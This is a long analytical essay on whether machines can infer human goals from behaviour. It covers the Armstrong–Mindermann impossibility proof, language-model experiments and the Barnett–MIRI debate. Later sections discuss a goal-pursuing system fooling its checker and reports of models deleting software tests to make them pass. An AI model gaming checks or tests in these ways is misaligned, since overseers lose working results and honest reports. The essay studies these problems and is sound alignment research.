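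Armstrong explains that human goals, human ideas about those goals and human ways of predicting people all evolved together, so someone who already has this machinery, which he calls an empathy machine, can predict people with little effort. People once applied it to the weather and explained storms by gods. "Thor is angry" is an easy thought for a human being, but a far more complicated theory than electromagnetism for anything that would have to build the idea of anger from nothing. A machine without human empathy could have all the world's video feeds and predict human behaviour perfectly, yet still conclude that people are fully rational, which Armstrong says "would not be wrong."

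That last sentence goes further than the proof. Someone who thinks brains contain states that represent goals would say the machine was wrong about a matter of fact, even if nothing in the policy could show it. The proof doesn't settle which view is right, because the observer in it has only a policy and no brain to examine. Veedrac's question therefore remains open, and a reader can reject Armstrong's philosophical reply to it while accepting every theorem.

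### Chess against a daughter

Armstrong also has a counter-example to Russell's story from his own life. When he played chess against his young daughter, he sometimes tried to lose to encourage her. He did not want to make it obvious, so he left her a trick to find, and sometimes she missed it and he won. He had wanted and planned to lose but failed, and Russell thought it absurd to say the same of Kasparov.

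Armstrong agrees that it would be absurd to say this of Kasparov in 1997, when he played the computer Deep Blue in public with $700,000 at stake. Armstrong is much less sure it would be absurd if Kasparov were playing his young daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars.

Kasparov might play the same moves against his daughter as against Deep Blue. Suppose that he wins nine games in ten when he tries to win and three in ten when he tries to lose without being caught. A win then triples the odds that he was trying to win, whoever his opponent was. If he plays his daughter, an observer might start with even odds that he is trying to win, and a win would leave a one in four chance that he was trying to lose. If he plays Deep Blue, the observer might start at 999 to 1, and a win would leave a chance of about one in 3,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from what the observer already knew about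 prize money and how fathers play with their children. As Armstrong notes, real dollars and Monopoly dollars are both pieces of coloured paper, and a machine cannot automatically tell that people care about only one of them.

The case is compatible with minimal rationality, because a father who leaves a trick for his daughter to find has chosen a sensible way to lose. His planner is not reversed. But the case does show that when Russell reasons from easy decisions to hard ones, he must also assume that the player wants the same thing in both. A man who takes every easy win in tournaments may want something else when he plays his daughter.

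### When no choice is obvious

Taken literally, minimal rationality excludes little. Of the three degenerate decompositions of the person who always drinks tea, it rules out only the anti-greedy one, in which the person loves coffee and never manages to pick it. The greedy decomposition, in which people want whatever they do, remains possible because such people always make the obvious choice. On that account, Lee Sedol wanted to play the moves he played. The indifferent decomposition also remains possible, since no choice is obvious to someone who wants nothing.

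Russell's fuller statement deals with indifference, because he says that people reveal their preferences when they choose the obvious action. To deal with the greedy account, he again has to assume that goals stay the same from easy positions to hard ones. Both additions are reasonable, but each is a normative assumption.

People also get easy choices wrong. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell lists weakness of will and loss of temper among people's departures from rationality, and neither has much to do with calculation. A man who lights a cigarette after swearing to give up smoking had only two options and understood both. Russell allows for such cases by saying that people "generally" make the obvious choice, but an observer still has to decide whether this cigarette is one of the exceptions.

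Russell thinks that people depart from rationality most by considering only the few options that their commitments leave open. While he was giving the interview, he said, he could have been trading stocks on his phone, joining a climate protest, or setting fire to the building for the insurance money. He did none of these because he had agreed to do the podcast, and he had agreed to that because he had written a book, and so on up a hierarchy of commitments. People could not manage their lives if they considered everything they could do at each moment.

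This makes "obvious" depend on things an observer cannot see. Someone who did not know about the promise to do the podcast would see a man passing up profitable trades, and might infer that he did not care about money. To know which choices are obvious to a person, the observer must know the person's commitments, and must infer those too from the person's behaviour or from general knowledge of how people live.

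Economists avoid some of this difficulty by offering direct choices. In Russell's example, they offer someone a ham and cheese pizza or one with bubblegum and pineapple, and infer a preference from the choice. The method works where someone can set out the options and the person has no reason to pretend. It would work less well on Alice, who called Bob's bet at poker either to win his money or because she was attracted to him. The call would be sensible with either motive, so we can't identify hers by assuming she is minimally rational, and she might not answer a direct question candidly with Bob across the table. Russell concedes that there may be cases of "genuine ambiguity" about what drives behaviour, and says that human cognition is still largely a mystery.

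### How much of the disagreement is emphasis

When the interviewer pressed him on the proof, Russell said that he and Armstrong do not radically disagree and that it may be "a matter of emphasis". The possibility of a reversed reading doesn't worry him, because people do a reasonably good job of inferring each other's preferences with the help of a little assumed rationality. (How good a job they do is a question for experiments.)

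Russell seems to be right that the two sides agree on the proof itself. He says that an observer has to make some assumptions, which is what the proof shows. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is no reason for despair. They hope a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function will let a machine infer the rest from enough data, and they call the search for such assumptions an ideal way to continue their work. Minimal rationality is an obvious candidate for such an assumption.

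What psychology can contribute is more disputed. Russell treats the limits that made Lee Sedol lose as facts about people that empirical psychology can discover. But before psychologists can call something a limit, they have to decide that it is not a goal. They call anchoring a bias because they assume that nobody wants to pay more for wine after seeing an unrelated high number. Armstrong assumes this too, and says in *Humans interpreting humans* that an agent with such a preference makes no sense if we think of it as human. Given that assumption, experiments can measure how strong the bias is and whom it affects. They cannot establish that it is a bias, so more experiments would not help a machine without the assumption tell whether anchoring is a bias or a preference.

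Russell's proposal for safe machines depends on this first step. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they ask permission and let people switch them off. But answering a question is also behaviour. If a machine thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the woman with the $1,000 bill is a reversed planner, it might ask her whether she really wanted the bill. A competent money-lover would say yes, and so would a coal-lover whose answers come out backwards, so the machine would remain 98 per cent sure however many times it asked.

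## The reply that language models have learned human judgements of intention

A machine that cannot get normative assumptions from behaviour has to get them from somewhere else. Its designers could study how people understand each other and build in what they find. Langley and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, reviewed what psychologists and neuroscientists know about theory of mind and urged AI researchers to draw on it, particularly for models that learn preferences. In January 2023 Armstrong suggested using language models as a shortcut. They may already have the assumptions because developers train them on human writing, which is full of people explaining what others did, what they wanted and where they went wrong.

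Armstrong, one of the two people who proved the impossibility result, thinks language models "do overcome" the problem for human beings. He still accepts the proof, but says that human text states or implies the normative assumptions the proof shows are needed, and that a user can get them from a model by asking. He adds that the model's words must refer to the right things in the world, and that it must extend its concepts to new situations as people would.

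Some evidence suggests that language can carry this kind of knowledge. Langley and colleagues report that children develop theory of mind earlier if their parents often mention thoughts and feelings when talking to them. But they also describe an experiment in which an adult who was writing with a marker didn't see it fall off the table and began searching at random. Infants of 12 to 18 months pointed to the marker or fetched it. They seemed to know that the adult wanted the marker and hadn't seen it fall, at an age when they could have learned little about such things from conversation. So people may rely partly on knowledge that they rarely need to put into words.

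### What GPT-3 made of Kasparov

Armstrong tested the idea on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, using Russell's example. In his first prompt, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize and moved his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, because he was passionate about chess and was playing for money and prestige. In the second prompt, Kasparov made the same move against his young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage. This time GPT-3 answered that nobody could say for certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess than about winning.

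The move is the same in both prompts, so the difference between the answers must come from the context and from what GPT-3 had learned about prize money and fathers.

Armstrong also tried a version of his earlier example of anger. He told GPT-3 that he had gone red in the face and shouted insults at some people, and asked whether he wished to help them. The answer was no, because shouting insults is usually a sign of anger or frustration. When he asked whether he might want to help them in any context, the answer was that he might, if they had done something wrong and he was trying to make them aware of it.

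These answers are sensible but weak evidence. A model that answered sensibly only half the time would get all four right one time in sixteen, and Armstrong both chose the prompts and judged the answers. The second prompt also says that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter, which nearly states the goal that GPT-3 then reported. The match against Deep Blue is so famous that GPT-3 could have answered the first prompt from what people have written about Kasparov, whatever move the prompt described. A harder test would use unknown people, leave out any words that name their aims, and include cases where the usual guess is wrong. Armstrong claimed only that GPT-3 had some judgement and that later models would have more.

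### Asking for the goal or predicting the behaviour

Armstrong's prompts all describe some behaviour and ask about the goal. A commenter, presumably Sören Mindermann since they called the impossibility paper "our paper", proposed instead having the model predict what a person with a given goal would do. The user would then look for the goals that predict the observed behaviour.

A user can question a model directly by describing what the man at the closed shop did and asking what he wanted. The model will probably answer that the man wanted to buy something and thought the shop was open. That answer has to depend, in some form, on judgements about which goals are possible, how common they are and how well they explain why he rattled the door, but the user sees only the conclusion.

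The inverted method takes these steps separately. Suppose the user lists three goals the man might have had, and the model estimates how likely someone with each goal would be to walk straight to the shop, rattle the door and go straight home. Bayes' rule then combines each estimate with the probability of the goal beforehand. With invented figures:

| What he wanted | Probability beforehand | Probability of his behaviour, given the goal | Product | Probability afterwards |
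|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 84% |
| A chat with the shopkeeper | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 14% |
| A walk | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 2% |

The language model acts as the planner here by turning a description of what someone wants into a description of what they do. It has an advantage over noisy rationality because it can also reproduce human mistakes, since people who write about going out for milk sometimes write about getting the opening hours wrong.

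This is also how the normative assumption enters the inference. Suppose the user adds a fourth goal, avoiding milk above all else. The model will predict that a man with this goal stays away from the shop, which rules the goal out. Under a reversed planner, a man who dreads milk would go looking for it, so the goal would remain possible. The model doesn't predict this behaviour, because hardly anyone writes about people who act this way.

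The commenter preferred inversion because direct questioning relies on written statements of the form "he did this, so he must have wanted that". The commenter thought such statements were rare and often wrong or incomplete, because goals are harder to put into words than behaviour. It is doubtful that they are rare, since novels, court reports and advice columns contain a great many of them. The claim that they are often inaccurate is stronger, because the people who write them are usually guessing.

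But inversion also requires goals to be described in words. The commenter conceded that a person's true reward function is complicated and that human text probably does not contain a description of it. A model would have to predict behaviour from a description unlike anything in its training data, and might do so badly.

A reply in the same thread, apparently from Armstrong, proposed instead having a conversation with a chat model, asking it what the person prefers, how to check that prediction, and what further information would help. For the man at the shop, an obvious check is whether he still goes when he knows it is closed. Such a conversation reveals some of the steps that direct questioning hides, although the model still supplies every answer.

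### Goals in words, and goals nobody listed

The commenter also pointed out that the goal has to exist in two forms, as a description for the language model and as a reward function for the machine that acts on it. A description such as "He wants milk" doesn't specify how far he would walk for it or whether he would accept oat milk.

One answer is to let the language model do the scoring. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as a stand-in for a reward function, prompting it with a user's description of the desired behaviour or a few examples, so that nobody had to write a formula. But the model fills in whatever the description leaves out, so its assumptions about what people generally want affect how it scores actions as well as how it infers intentions. If it wrongly assumes that the man would accept oat milk, it will score buying oat milk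 too highly even if it has correctly inferred why he went out.

Several goals may also explain the same behaviour. In the table, the man's behaviour is equally likely whether he wants milk or a chat, so milk remains six times as probable as a chat. More varied behaviour would help here, as the commenter expected. If the man is carrying an empty bag, and people who want milk are four times as likely to bring one as people who want a chat, the odds rise to 24 to 1. This does not contradict the proof, because the language model has already fixed the planner. The extra evidence also cannot identify a goal that is missing from the table, such as burglary, even though a burglar testing the lock would rattle the door too.

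Direct questioning avoids the need for a list, but the reasons a model gives for its answers can be poor. In one case in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was told that someone had put down block D, and had to infer from that single move which arrangement of blocks they were building. The model rated every goal equally likely because none of them mentioned D's position. The equal ratings may have been correct, but the reason was bad, because a builder may move D only to get at a block that the goal does mention. The model also concluded that the goals were equally probable because each explained the move equally well, which follows only if they were equally probable to begin with. The milk and chat rows show the difference between how well a goal explains a move and how probable the goal is.

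### Whose judgements does the model supply?

Another commenter repeated Armstrong's prompts on two versions of GPT-3. One, text-davinci-003, gave the same results as his. The original davinci gave a huge range of creative answers that were no use for inferring goals. The commenter attributed the difference to OpenAI's training of text-davinci-003 on human feedback.

This doesn't show that the original model lacked the assumptions. It had been trained only to continue text, and a question about Kasparov could continue as an exam paper, a short story or an argument on a forum. The model may have absorbed many people's ideas about each other, both sensible and silly, without being trained to prefer the sensible ones. If so, Armstrong is right that the assumptions are in the text, but text alone doesn't determine which of them to use. The people who gave the feedback, or the company that instructed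 them, made that choice.

The commenter noted that OpenAI had not revealed how it did this training and could have used different groups of people working to different specifications. This leaves open whether a machine that learned human values through a language model would also need human feedback, and who would organise it.

The answer depends partly on what the feedback is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the annotators whose judgements shape a model. They may extend the designers' judgements, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority. If they only extend the designers' judgements, then a model's account of why the man went to the shop is the company's account, passed on by the annotators. If they provide evidence, they can be wrong about him, and it would help to recruit annotators who know people like him. Authority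 is the hardest role to defend in this case, because if anyone has authority over what the man wanted, it is the man himself. Annotators also disagree, so whoever trains the model has to decide how to combine their answers.

### Systems that combine the two methods

Researchers have since built systems that resemble the proposal in the comments. They start from Bayesian theory of mind, which *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) credits with keeping beliefs and desires as separate variables. A user can change the man's belief about the opening hours, leave his desire for milk alone, and see what he would do. But someone has to specify by hand how the world works, what the person might value and how likely each action is, and performance can suffer when real behaviour violates these assumptions. A language model can do some of this work, though how much it does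 varies between systems.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models...* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called LIRAS. In it, a language model that can also read images turns instructions and pictures into a small formal model of the situation, including the objects, the possible actions, and the goals and beliefs a person might have. A separate program then does the Bayesian calculation.

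One test uses a maze in which a player collects keys to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. In one example, the player ignores the nearest keys and heads for one on the right. If each key opens only one door, the player is probably after gem B, because someone after any other gem would have taken the nearer keys. If keys are reusable, the key on the right opens both doors on the way to gem A, so A becomes about as likely as B. People's judgements and LIRAS's ratings both changed in this way when the instructions changed. The language models that Ying and colleagues questioned directly, including OpenAI's o3, still rated B more likely.

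Ying and colleagues took human judgements as their standard because, they argued, such questions have no true answer to check against. They measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In a test about a student choosing between food trucks, some of them out of sight, LIRAS reached 0.75 on what the student wanted and o3 reached 0.45. On how hard an astronaut found different kinds of terrain to cross, o3 scored 0.80 and LIRAS 0.75. A more informative comparison keeps the language model the same, which in LIRAS is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model. When Ying and colleagues had Gemini write the formal model as before but then asked it for the answer directly, agreement on what the student wanted fell from 0.75 to 0.19. Newer models may need less help with the calculation.

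This is good evidence that inversion works better than direct questioning, at least with that model. It has little bearing on Armstrong's claim, because Ying and colleagues themselves built the assumption about errors, noisy rationality, into LIRAS. The language model selects which goals and beliefs to consider, but it never has to judge whether an action was a mistake.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves that judgement to the language model. The system prompts the model to propose possible beliefs and goals and to estimate how likely each action would be given each combination. The system also determines how much of the person's mind to consider. In one example, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange them. The task is to infer whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM first considers only the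 state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and puts the probability that she believes they are fresh at 50 per cent.

AutoToM then checks whether this model scores high enough. The score is the negative of the answer's entropy, which measures uncertainty, minus a small penalty for the model's complexity. An even split has an entropy of 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, just below the required −0.693. It therefore adds Kavya's goal and her action to the model. These help because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would not knowingly use damaged roses. That inference applies Russell's minimal rationality, and here it comes from the language model's estimates.

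In the February 2025 version, AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent correct across five sets of theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4o, the language model it uses, averaged 63.4 per cent when asked directly. The gap was widest on a set with very long descriptions (75.5 per cent against 44) and narrow on a set of short stories like Kavya's (86.9 against 82.4). Zhang and colleagues also report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misses a mental variable that matters. The scoring rule may not catch such errors, because it rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. If AutoToM considered only milk and a walk for the man at the shop, it could become nearly certain of milk and stop without considering the shopkeeper.

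Other systems use language models to interpret what people say as well as what they do. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes one called CLIPS, in which a language model scores how likely the speaker would be to give an instruction under each plan they might have. If the man asked a helper to find somewhere else that was open, the model would give the request a higher score if he planned to buy milk than if he planned to take a walk.

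The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) comes closest to the proposal in the comments. It builds something with a human partner who sees the target from a different side, and it must work out the partner's goal. A language model predicts what the partner would do for each candidate target, and a second step compares these predictions with the partner's actions. The language model does the planning throughout, but the robot starts with a list of candidate targets.

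According to *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), recent work that uses theory of mind to help language models collaborate remains confined to game-like or synthetic settings. In a game, the designer can limit the possible goals and assign one to each player, so the system has a short list to search and the researchers know the right answer. In the case of the man at the closed shop, the system has no such list and the researchers have no known answer to check against.

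## The view that human-like judgement would still not be enough

Some people accept that a language model may come to judge the man at the closed shop exactly as his neighbours do, and judge everyone else equally well, but still think that most of the problem would remain. A machine that helps the man has to plan better than he does, often in situations that neither he nor his neighbours have faced. It also has to act on what it knows about him.

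### Accurate prediction leads only to imitation

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano considers a plan for safe AI in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers what the user wants and tries to bring it about, asking questions along the way. He finds the plan promising, but it assumes that someone can model a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values the person is pursuing.

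To isolate this assumption, Christiano makes everything else as easy as he can. The machine has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is wide open and very hard even for simple decisions in a toy world. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer with the same information cannot succeed without normative assumptions. Christiano complains that nobody knows how to write down the right ones.

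Suppose the man goes out for milk on ten Sunday evenings, and the shop has closed early on four of them. Two helpers use the same predictor, which correctly predicts what he does on all ten evenings. One helper assumes that he makes no mistakes, so it concludes that he wanted milk on six evenings and a walk to a closed shop on the other four, and it arranges those outcomes. The other assumes that he forgets about early closing, so it buys milk before the shop closes on all ten evenings. Both helpers predict his behaviour perfectly, so more accurate predictions could not give a reason to prefer the second.

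This is why Christiano says that a perfectly accurate model of a person takes a machine to imitation "and no farther". Any improvement on the person's behaviour has to come from modelling the person's mistakes, which he calls "the main affair".

Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes can be good enough for driving from one place to another, but doubts it would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. A mayor who approves a ring road may have trusted a bad traffic forecast or wanted the road for reasons unrelated to traffic, and neither is a random error.

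He also doubts that fully describing how people fall short of their goals would be any easier than fully describing human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning cannot produce that description either, because it selects models for their accuracy. He doesn't expect much help from asking what the human brain is optimising. The likeliest principled answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them. Enough cognitive science might give a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

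### Predicting what people call a mistake

A language model can predict both the man's walk to the locked door and what he says there. If someone asked him whether he had made a mistake, he would say yes, and a machine could use predicted answers like this one as its model of mistakes.

Christiano's table already contains these verdicts, since answering a question is one of the things a person does. Language models therefore add no evidence that the table lacked. They make it practical to use one part of the table, where people comment on their own and each other's behaviour, as a guide to the rest. Trusting people's comments over the rest of their behaviour is a normative assumption, though an attractive one.

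A machine that makes this assumption can go beyond imitation. The man would say that he would never have gone if he had known the hours. The machine has the correct hours, so it can combine them with his verdict and get him milk on all ten Sundays. This seems to answer Christiano in cases where people recognise their mistakes as soon as they learn the facts.

This answer is weaker for the ring road. Ten years after the road opens, residents may still disagree about whether it was a mistake, and the same resident may answer differently when asked about noise than when asked about journey times. A machine that predicts all these judgements perfectly still has to decide which to follow.

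A machine that follows a person's verdicts is also limited by that person's judgement. Suppose someone makes twenty mistakes a year and would recognise fifteen of them on learning the facts. A machine that imitates the person's behaviour repeats all twenty, while one that follows the person's verdicts repeats only the five that the person would defend. The second machine judges as well as the person does, which is better than the person behaves, but nobody who relies on the person's verdicts will notice the remaining five mistakes.

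A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that when a preference is undefined or very uncertain, the machine could protect the person's ability to choose, even if the result is predictably a little worse than the best one. For example, a machine that does not know whether to serve tea or coffee could offer both. This is sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann's bound on regret still applies, because someone who loved coffee and always chose wrongly would take the tea. The suggestion is also hard to apply to a city, where every road uses land that people might have wanted for something else.

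### Whether the words refer to the right things

Armstrong attached two caveats to his claim that language models overcome the problem. One was that the models work on descriptions, so a machine might write fluently about ensuring human flourishing without meaning by "human" and "flourishing" what people mean. Connecting words to the things they stand for is called *symbol grounding*.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was no obstacle. People write that dogs are mammals more often than they write that they are reptiles, because dogs are mammals, so a model that learns the patterns of text also learns about dogs. Another reader added that text-davinci-003 easily handled basic physical intuitions that the video models of the time got completely wrong. These are good reasons to think a model can learn what words refer to. Models that read images as well as text, like the one in LIRAS,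 make the case stronger.

A reply, apparently from Armstrong, focused on a machine's goal rather than its knowledge. If the goal is stated in words, the machine can make it easier to reach by letting the meaning of those words change. For example, a household machine might have to make the sentence "there is milk in the fridge" true while also deciding what counts as milk. It could then avoid a trip to the shop by counting a jug of white sauce as milk.

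The commenter answered that this happens only when one system both pursues the goal and interprets it. A separate language model gains nothing from a full fridge, so it would still classify the sauce as sauce. The reply was that the system pursuing the goal would then gain by fooling the language model, for instance by pouring the sauce into a milk carton. Separating the two systems seems to help, because it turns a problem about meaning into the more familiar problem of building a checker that is hard to fool. How well this works depends on how much more capable the goal-pursuing system is than the checker.

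The same disagreement continued in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post that revisits Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. One commenter argued that no publicly known training technique gives good reason to believe that a model's goals concern things in the world rather than the signs of those things that reach the model. As evidence, the commenter said that current models often seek the appearance of success. Another commenter pointed out that current models, when they have to make software pass its tests, delete the tests less often than earlier models did. This suggests that developers can shift a model's goals from passing tests towards producing working software.

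The second commenter admitted that developers might only have replaced one goal about appearances with another, but saw no reason to expect that. Counting deleted tests cannot show whether this happened, because a model would leave the tests alone whether its goal was to produce working software or to appear to have that goal. Looking inside the model might reveal which goal it had, but as with Alice at the poker table, only to someone who already knew what the parts stood for.

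### Whether the concepts extend to new situations

Armstrong also cautioned that nobody has a definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers all future situations. A machine would have to extend these concepts as people would and avoid dangerous edge cases.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger in a 2016 talk with a fable about a machine built to produce smiles. At first the machine can do this only by making people happy, and the results are good. After an upgrade, it asks to inject people with heroin. Its programmers forbid it to administer drugs, and after another upgrade it looks for ways to make people's brains produce their own opiates. Smiling stopped being a good sign of happiness once the upgrades gave the machine other ways to cause it.

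The commenter who had dismissed the grounding problem expected concepts such as flourishing to extend well if they are *natural abstractions*, concepts that very different learners would all form because of how the world is organised. Another reader objected that human usage leaves much of "flourishing" unspecified. The commenter agreed that people have no unified concept of it, and suggested aiming for what the popular concepts share, or for improvements that everyone could support. That would rule out the opiates, but it would give less guidance where people's ideas of a good life conflict, as they do about work, religion and family.

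A sceptic in a related discussion expected a machine's concepts to match human ones for things like electrons, but less well for anything to do with actions. The sceptic's example was "easy to understand". People have this notion because thinking takes them effort, and a machine that has nothing like effort might not have it. A model trained on human writing will at least have learned how people use the phrase, but it might not apply it in the same way to things that no human has tried to understand.

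People also disagree about how much a small error would matter. Yudkowsky imagines a future that preserves everything people value except boredom, in which they replay one excellent experience for ever. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies that this is a very particular way of being slightly wrong. The example does not show that a small inaccuracy across all values would be as bad as losing one entirely.

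### Inferring unseen values from known ones

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers the most developed reason for optimism about new situations. People care about far more than their behaviour reveals. He does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to run away from one, so a machine that has correctly learned every value he has revealed could still assign any value to the scorpion. He calls this the *value generalization problem*.

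An AI could predict a person's values from other people's, as Spotify does when it recommends bands a listener has never heard. De Font-Reaulx thinks this works for music but not in general, because many values depend on highly personal circumstances and there is no data on how people react to a catastrophe that has never happened.

Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. He argues that human values look like an untidy list but have a rational structure, in which people value many things because they expect those things to lead to others. A Bayesian theory of mind that represents this structure can reason from one value to another as well as from actions to values.

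In his notation, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes *x* that it affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value connected with *x* if *o* happens, minus the expected value if *o* does not happen. The probabilities are the person's own.

His example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0. She puts her risk of flu at 4 per cent with the vaccine and 10 per cent without it, so the vaccine's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes the needle by 1, the vaccination is worth 5 to her, and a machine can predict that she will want it even if she has never mentioned vaccines. If she knows that she is immune, the impact is zero and the vaccination is worth −1.

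De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have missed this because they represent human values with utility functions, which specify how much someone values each outcome but not why. A machine using inverse reinforcement learning might infer from Miriam's behaviour at the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then keep offering her vaccinations after she became immune.

This is a good answer for scorpions, and for many new dangers. People can be sure that others would not want an unprecedented disaster, because it would destroy so much that they already value. But the argument depends on r, the value of things for their own sake, which the structure does not supply. An online discussion of value learning gives the example of someone who likes both dancing and sugar. Everyone can see that this person should not give up dancing forever to stay at home and eat sugar, but the formula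 gives that answer only if someone has already set the two values correctly. The formula helps least with flourishing, the concept that worries Armstrong most, because people probably value that for itself too.

The formula also depends on the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx mentions someone who smokes only because they believe that smoking hardly affects their health. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to them, serious illness is worth −1,000, and they believe smoking adds nothing to their risk. The formula then gives smoking a value of 10. If smoking actually adds 5 percentage points to the risk, the same calculation with accurate beliefs gives 10 − 50 = −40. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which figure a machine should act on. To choose −40, the machine has to treat the belief as a mistake, which brings back Christiano's problem.

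### The argument over what GPT-4 showed

A machine might judge mistakes well, extend its concepts correctly and still not act on what it knows. This possibility was central to a long argument that Matthew Barnett had in October 2023 with Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

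*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them. A machine that understands them might still lie about them or say nothing. Specifying them means having a function that anyone can query to find out how good an outcome is. Barnett argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was close to being such a function, because its answers about whether an outcome was good were nearly as reliable as an average person's, though he does not claim that it cared about human values. He argues that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make a machine care about them, that specifying them had turned out to be easier than expected, and that MIRI should therefore be somewhat more hopeful.

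He had evidence for this reading of MIRI's past. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, a fairly realistic fictional picture of AI. Both stories seem to be about instructions that leave out what people want.

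Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligent machine to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes mattered because someone has to get it into the machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Even if bearings are a real part of the machine, better ones give no reason to expect it to work.

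Barnett replied that this rebutted a claim he had explicitly said he was not making. He had said several times that MIRI never thought AI would fail to understand human values.

There is written evidence for both sides. In an early abstract of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that formal specifications could fit human intentions poorly, which sounds like Barnett's account. According to a later version, which Soares quoted in his defence, a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act as intended. The two statements are compatible, and MIRI seems to have believed both. Barnett thought that what MIRI believed ten years earlier mattered much less than whether its current arguments were right.

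### Human judgement under strong optimisation

Bensinger asked what was gained by querying a model about values when people could already query a person. A commenter similarly noted that a very short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model built into the machine could follow every step of its planning. The defenders of the model seem to be right about this, since a standard is of little use if it is impractical to consult.

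Soares objected to using human-like judgement as the standard. He wrote that the hard part is finding concepts that stay good when a powerful machine pursues them as far as it can, not knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He did not think that people's answers to moral dilemmas contain such concepts.

A made-up example shows what he may have in mind. A city has a thousand possible transport plans. Ten are excellent, ten look just as good but would do serious harm, and the rest are mediocre and look it. An official who picks three plans at random and takes the best-looking one has about a 3 per cent chance of choosing a harmful plan. A machine that uses the official's judgement to search all thousand has a 50 per cent chance of choosing one. If the harmful plans look even slightly better than the excellent ones, the machine will choose a harmful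 plan every time. The same judgement becomes dangerous when the machine uses it because the machine searches more widely.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger similarly concluded that the same model might be safe as a chatbot but unsafe in control of a robot, because a robot can do many more things and so has more chances to exploit any gap between its values and people's. Another commenter doubted that text and the world differ much where values are concerned.

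Barnett asked Soares whether he thought ordinary people were unable to find concepts worth optimising. Soares replied that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by referring a machine to what people would conclude instead of writing the conclusion down. But he thought referring the machine to a language model's picture of a person would probably give much worse results, because small flaws in how the model represents human reflection would compound. Asked for a prediction, he said he did not expect upcoming models trained only on data from before 1990 to come up with this indirect approach by themselves, though he considered this only a loose test of the ability in question.

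The two sides ended up closer than they had first seemed. Barnett accepted that a human-level specification might fail when a machine optimises it to the extreme, and hoped that large numbers of human-level systems with good values would help people deal with that. One commenter thought the two sides had been using "human values" in different senses, with Barnett meaning what people say when asked and MIRI meaning something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Barnett had anticipated this, pointing out that Yudkowsky wrote of the judgements "you would make" in his essay about the burning building, and had said elsewhere that he was not asking for perfect alignment.

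Barnett's standard is high enough for a machine that only has to buy milk, but a machine that searches for the best possible future probably needs a higher one. Nobody has shown how to get that higher standard from human judgements.

### Why a machine might know and not act

A machine that correctly inferred that the man wanted milk would have solved the problem Armstrong and Mindermann posed, even if it then did something else. The gap between knowing what someone wants and acting on it therefore limits what follows from Armstrong's claim about inference, but it is not an objection to the claim itself.

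A defender of MIRI's view in the same discussion explained the gap by saying that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry will make wrong predictions, and training will correct it, but indifference to human welfare need not make a machine any worse at predicting chemical reactions.

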